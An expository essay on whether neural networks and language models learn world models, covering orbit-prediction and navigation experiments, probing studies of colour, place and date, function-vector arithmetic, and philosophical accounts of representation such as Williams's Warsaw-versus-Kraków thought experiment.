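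Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They reasoned that how a learner generalises from a few examples reveals what it has understood, so a network that already encoded masses and distances should easily learn to predict forces.

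The network's predictions did not lead back to Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a program that looked up the two most similar stored cases, and its predictions led back to Newton's law every time. So even a program that only matches new cases to old ones can generalise correctly if someone has already described the cases in the right terms.

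The same study found that networks trained on Othello tend to treat different boards alike when the same moves are legal on both. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned only as much of the board as they needed. The Manhattan network also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it distinguishes the intersections within each group, so grouping by legal moves is not evidence that a network lacks a map.

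In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant bins. Training only partly corrected this. A network is unlikely to discover a law that depends on distance if it cannot tell how far apart two positions are.

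Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. Given only the most recent ones, it came to encode the force. The reason is that Newton's law needs very little history. For a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*Δ*t*²,

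where *r*(*t*) is now its position and *a* is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With only two positions to go on, a network cannot easily fit a whole ellipse, so it has to find the pull.

The reply shows that transformers can learn orbital mechanics, but not that they will learn them without help. Liu and colleagues shortened the history because they knew that Newton's law depends only on the recent past. They also used a simpler world, with one planet and a fixed sun.

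*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why predicting orbits alone may not be enough for a network to learn a world model. It assumes that networks prefer simple solutions, with complexity measured by how many inputs a solution has to combine at once. For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the hidden variables behind the data. With several tasks, a network can recover the variables once and reuse them. If there are *d* hidden variables, this is simpler whenever reusing them reduces complexity by a total of more than *d*² across the tasks. With three variables and a reduction of 2 per task, five tasks would be enough, since 10 is more than 9. The theorem concerns idealised learners, but it could explain why a network predicts positions well without having learned anything it can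 readily use to predict forces.

### Modelling in part and unevenly

Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers study a network's "world modeling", meaning its various abilities to represent its surroundings and use those representations, instead of asking whether it has a world model. Their comparison of the three original Manhattan networks makes the proposal attractive.

| Trained on | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection read correctly | Full set of legal turns read correctly | Error when steered by the compass | Detour test passed |
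|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

The first two networks encode direction well enough to be useful, but their maps are poor, so Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about them. The third network differs enough to need a separate verdict. The abilities also develop at different times. One percent of the way through training, a smaller random-walk network already encoded the full set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections.

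The proposal fits Artiga's suspicion that "structural representation" names a collection of abilities that can occur separately. It is also more useful to an engineer, because a network with a bad map needs better information about the streets, while one that loses its place on long journeys needs more practice on them.

The proposal risks counting almost any network as modelling something. Even the program that drops discs into random columns gets most of its moves right. Researchers can avoid this only by saying in advance what each ability requires and which result would show that a network lacks it. The test for connections between streets does not yet meet that standard, because Beckmann and colleagues discount failures on it.

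It is also unclear how well the approach carries over to less tidy worlds. Manhattan has a fixed number of intersections, and a given turn from one of them always leads to the same place. The researchers could label every position and check every street because they had the true map, but no such map exists for most of what people write about.

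## Whether a system trained on text can represent anything beyond text

The network with a map of Manhattan was trained on lists of turns, so a sceptic could say that it maps which turns follow which, and not the streets themselves. The difference hardly matters here, because the streets determine exactly which lists of turns are possible. The world constrains text less strictly, because people write fiction, repeat mistakes and discuss places that no longer exist. A language model could therefore learn a great deal about which words follow which without learning what the world is like.

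### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has no experience of the things the castaways write about, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. When she mentions coconuts, it sends back the sort of thing her friend would have said. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, because nothing it has learned connects the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. They think the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

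They also expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and that a super-intelligent octopus should do even better. This undermines the prediction, but the worry remains because the octopus could give perfect answers using only patterns among signals. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the point more generally. A model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in how people describe the world rather than in the world itself.

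Bender and Koller asked about understanding, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) asks the narrower question of whether a model's internal states could represent coconuts, regardless of what the model understands. The octopus story is most convincing if a state can represent coconuts only by responding to them. But a map represents a city without responding to it, so Williams assumes a structural account of representation is correct and works out what it implies for models that process only text.

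### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found several matches between language models and the world. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied colours in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, using a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the samples given that name and located the result in a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then gave three language models sentences such as "the skirt is red", using the same sentences for every colour, and recorded the activation vectors for the colour words.

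Abdou and colleagues compared the two spaces by representational similarity analysis. Their score is the share of comparisons on which the two spaces agree about which pair is more alike, minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, or roughly 62% agreement and 38% disagreement. The match is modest but too strong to attribute to chance. Vectors made by counting which words occur near each colour word scored up to 0.17, and fastText, a simpler way of learning word vectors from text, scored 0.23. Abdou and colleagues consider the larger models markedly better than the counts, but BERT was barely ahead of fastText on this measure.

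Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of places and dates in existing models, including the Llama-2 family. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation vectors. For places the probe had not seen, the largest Llama-2 model's vectors accounted for 91% of the variation in location, but only 36% among places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% of the variation in the dates of newspaper headlines.

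A probe could predict the locations of places around the world well even if the model encoded only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan". The probe could learn to output a latitude of 46 degrees north for the first and 36 for the second. It would then put both Lille and Marseille at 46 degrees, which is roughly right for each, even though the model has no information about which is further north.

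Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a language model encodes locations by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than it put the place itself. This share was 7% in the ordinary test and 16% for places in the missing countries, where guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They regard this as weak evidence that the model encodes locations, since it might instead encode membership of larger regions that cross borders.

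### Matching the world by matching words

Even if a model's vectors matched colours or places perfectly, the match might be a by-product of their match with the statistics of words. The word counts in the colour study show that text carries some of the structure of colour, and such counts also carry rough geographic information. Vectors that match these statistics would therefore also resemble colours and places, even if the model used only the match with words. Similarly, a photocopy of a map resembles the city it shows, even if the person working the copier has never heard of that city.

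Williams therefore asks whether models exploit these matches, and splits this into two questions. One is whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states, which is called **causal sensitivity**. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and that the colours happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. The colours represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

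**Success relevance** is whether a closer match with the supposed target brings more success, as in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between its own states, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog gets fed.

### Turning countries into capitals

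Williams's best evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). The researchers gave GPT2-Medium, a fairly small model with 24 layers, a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they worked out which word the model would produce if processing stopped there. Just before the answer appeared, the word was "Poland". At layer 19, one part of the network added a vector to the model's state, and the word became "Warsaw".

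Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and inserted it into a prompt unrelated to capitals. The prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before "China" was due again, so the model would normally have continued with "China". When they replaced the usual additions at several late layers with the saved vector, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

The results were less consistent across the whole set of countries and territories. On average, the correct capital rose from about the tenth most likely word to the third, and it became the top word in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and the model usually repeated the country's name. Occasionally it named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had formed only weak associations for countries its training text seldom mentioned.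 The method also had a weaker effect on capitals in a larger model, GPT-J.

When the experiment works, it shows that the vectors' relative positions matter, because a single step can lead from many countries to their capitals only if each capital lies in about the same direction from its country. The king and queen example relied on such steps in simpler word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example Paris − France + Italy = Rome. The researchers did the arithmetic there, whereas GPT2-Medium does it while answering. Williams speculates that a model might work out the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland. The experiment doesn't establish that, since the model may have learned the step in training and used the France and Paris example only as a cue.

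Merullo and colleagues used the same method to capitalise words, such as turning "brown" into "Brown". It worked better than it had for capital cities, producing the right word in 53.5% of cases and having no effect in only 4%. Capitalisation is a relation between two pieces of text, so finding a vector that carries out a relation does not show whether the model is relating a country to a city or one word to another.

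### If Poland moved its capital

To separate the two, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. Nobody retrains the model, so its answer is still "Warsaw".

| | Most people write | The capital is | "Warsaw" as a prediction of text | "Warsaw" as a statement about Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Warsaw | Warsaw | Right | Right |
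| After the move | Warsaw | Kraków | Right | Wrong |

The model is internally identical in both rows. If its task is to predict text, its internal states still work properly after the move, but if its task is to answer questions about Poland, they have caused an error. We cannot decide what the states represent until we know the task.

An observer could describe the task either way, so Williams looks for a fact that would settle which description is right. He adopts Shea's function-based theory, on which a system's task is to bring about the outcomes that explain why it came to behave as it does. Identifying a language model's task therefore means looking at its training.

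In the first stage, the model reads text and predicts each next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. Suppose a blogger wrongly writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05 receives a penalty of about 3.0. If it had given "Sydney" 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1. True statements usually receive lower penalties because people write them more often, but whether a statement is true does not affect how the penalty is calculated. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce likely text, so "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the move.

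Chatbots usually go through a further stage of training, in which human reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the training of the language model. The developers may ask reviewers to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Reviewers can then choose a clumsy answer over a fluent one because the fluent one is false. According to Williams, the meaning and truth of the answers then help to explain the model's behaviour, so giving true answers can become part of its task. After the move, the chatbot's answer "Warsaw" would fail the standard set by its own training.

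Some philosophers find it hard to accept that what a system represents depends on its history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an imaginary creature that is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no history. Similarly, a random-number generator might happen to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. The result would answer every question as the chatbot does, but on this view it would have no task and could not get anything wrong. A defender can reply that origins matter in other cases too, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But the view would still imply that studying a model's weights alone could not establish what the model represents.

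### The beliefs of the reviewers

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that the second stage of training changes what a model represents, but argues that the change is towards human beliefs, not the world. In the Warsaw case, for example, reviewers who had missed the news would mark "Warsaw" as correct and "Kraków" as a mistake. Williams says that next-word training does not aim at truth because it would not register a likely but false continuation as an error. By that standard, training on feedback does not aim at truth either, because it would not register a falsehood that the reviewers believe.

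However, requiring training to catch every falsehood seems too strict. A geography teacher also marks answers by what she believes, but we don't conclude that her pupils learn only about her opinions, because her beliefs depend on the facts and she will change her marking if an atlas shows she is wrong. Reviewers connect a model's training to the world in the same way if they look things up, but not if they reward whatever sounds right. The objection is also weaker when nobody's opinion decides the outcome, as when developers reward a model for writing code that passes a test.

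### What would show that a model uses the match

We can know what task a model performs without knowing how it performs it. A model trained only to predict text might still use facts about the world to do so. For instance, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's real capital and then change it to a wrong one. Conversely, a chatbot whose task includes telling the truth might do well enough using only patterns of words.

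Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's vectors represent real relations or the statistics of words. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of the vectors in two ways, once to match the real relations more closely and once to match the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helped the model more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". Researchers would also have to choose the right measure of success, which is probably how well the model predicts text if it was trained only to predict the next word, and how often its answers are true if it was trained on feedback.

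The closest study to this so far is by Yida Chen and colleagues in 2023, which Williams discusses. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the activation vectors towards or away from the values for a city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams objects that both models were trained only to predict the next word, so Chen and colleagues should have scored likely answers instead of true ones. Williams also objects that they did not test whether disturbing the activations' match with word statistics would reduce performance as much. The second objection seems more serious, because for a question like "Which country is Tokyo in?" the likely answer and the true one are nearly always the same.

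One difficulty with the proposed experiment is that "the statistics of words" covers more than one structure. Counts of nearby words may favour Sydney, but the words that follow "the capital of Australia is" presumably favour Canberra. If a model did better when its vectors matched the real capitals, a sceptic could say that it was using these more detailed statistics, so researchers would need to specify the rival statistics before the experiment. Both candidates might also be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models do represent things, training so unlike ours may have led them to track features of the world for which people have no concepts.

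### Other accounts of how text could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain representation mainly by function rather than structural similarity. Like Dretske, they require a state to carry information about a thing and to have the function of doing so. They think training can give a state that function. They claim only that some states of language models meet these conditions, not that the models understand anything.

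A text-only model gets its information through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from others, who had learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Williams is less confident that the links carry enough information, since people often use words when the things they name are absent or imaginary.

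*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that reference looks too thin if it requires only a historical chain from a model's output to some person's use of the word, and from there to an object. Requiring a function helps, because inheriting a word through that chain would not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, think that training for factual accuracy can supply the function. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can supply it in limited domains such as board games, where training may preserve an internal state because it tracks the board. Williams could agree, since a network's overall task may be to predict the next move while one of its internal states has the narrower function of tracking the pieces.

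Jacqueline Harding's 2023 account of representation in language models has three criteria, one of which is use. As Williams describes it, researchers test for use by altering a state and seeing whether the model performs worse on a task. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. This avoids arguments about the model's past, and it suits an engineer who wants to know which states matter for answering questions about capitals. But it cannot settle the Warsaw case, because one researcher could stipulate that the task is to give true answers and another that it is to produce likely text.

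In their 2024 account, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul require a world model to have a structure that matches real things and processes and also makes accurate planning and rewarding action possible "back in the real world". A language model's answer can help a tourist find the Polish parliament, but it is the tourist who acts. On a strict reading, a model that only produces text would not have a world model by itself, however well its vectors matched the map of Europe.

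Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that any of the leading theories explains how a system first comes to represent. Wu distinguishes states that merely encode statistical regularities from states that a system uses according to what they are about. Wu argues that theories of content explain what a state is about only by assuming that the system is already organised to use states in the second way. Dretske, for example, held that a state acquires the function of indicating something while the animal is learning. Wu objects that the animal must already have the machinery to use an indicator.

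Human feedback can give a model a standard of truth because the reviewers already have thoughts about Poland. If Wu is right, Williams has explained how a standard might pass from people to a machine, but not how such standards arose. That is a gap in the theory of representation, which Williams's argument takes for granted, rather than an error in the argument itself. Wu does not claim that existing theories are wrong about the questions they were designed to answer.

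One of Wu's requirements for misrepresentation is that the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only to an observer. This bears on the Warsaw case because a text-only model that answers "Warsaw" after the move has no access to anything that would reveal the mistake. It is in the same position as the frog that swallows a dummy and registers no conflict.

### Models that look things up, see and act

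Many current systems can search the web, run code and keep notes between steps. A chatbot with a search tool could find the announcement from Poland, notice that it conflicts with its planned answer of "Warsaw", and say "Kraków" instead. The announcement is still text, but searching lets the system discover some of its own errors. It is less clear which part of the system represents the new capital. The language model's weights still favour "Warsaw", and the correction exists only in the text the system has just retrieved. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask more generally whether the content belongs to the model, to a planning component or to the whole loop of searching and answering.

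Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. An octopus that received photographs along its cable could learn which patches of colour tend to occur together without connecting any of them to coconuts, much as the photo program associated snow with wolves. Linking the word "coconut" to a picture of one connects two internal states, but does not explain what either has to do with coconuts.

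They say the same about giving a model a body. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used a language model to turn the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into steps such as finding a sponge. If the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, the model's states gain no new function, even though its output now guides a robot arm.

Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, learn from images, language, the robot's posture and its movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot to bring about a particular result. If that result is picking up a sponge, success does not depend on what anyone wrote or believed about it, so it would connect those states to the world much more directly than a reviewer's approval would. But if a robot learns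 only by copying recorded movements, its training penalises it for departing from the recording, not for missing the sponge. If someone has moved the sponge since the recording, a robot that reaches for the old spot would be like the model that still answers "Warsaw".
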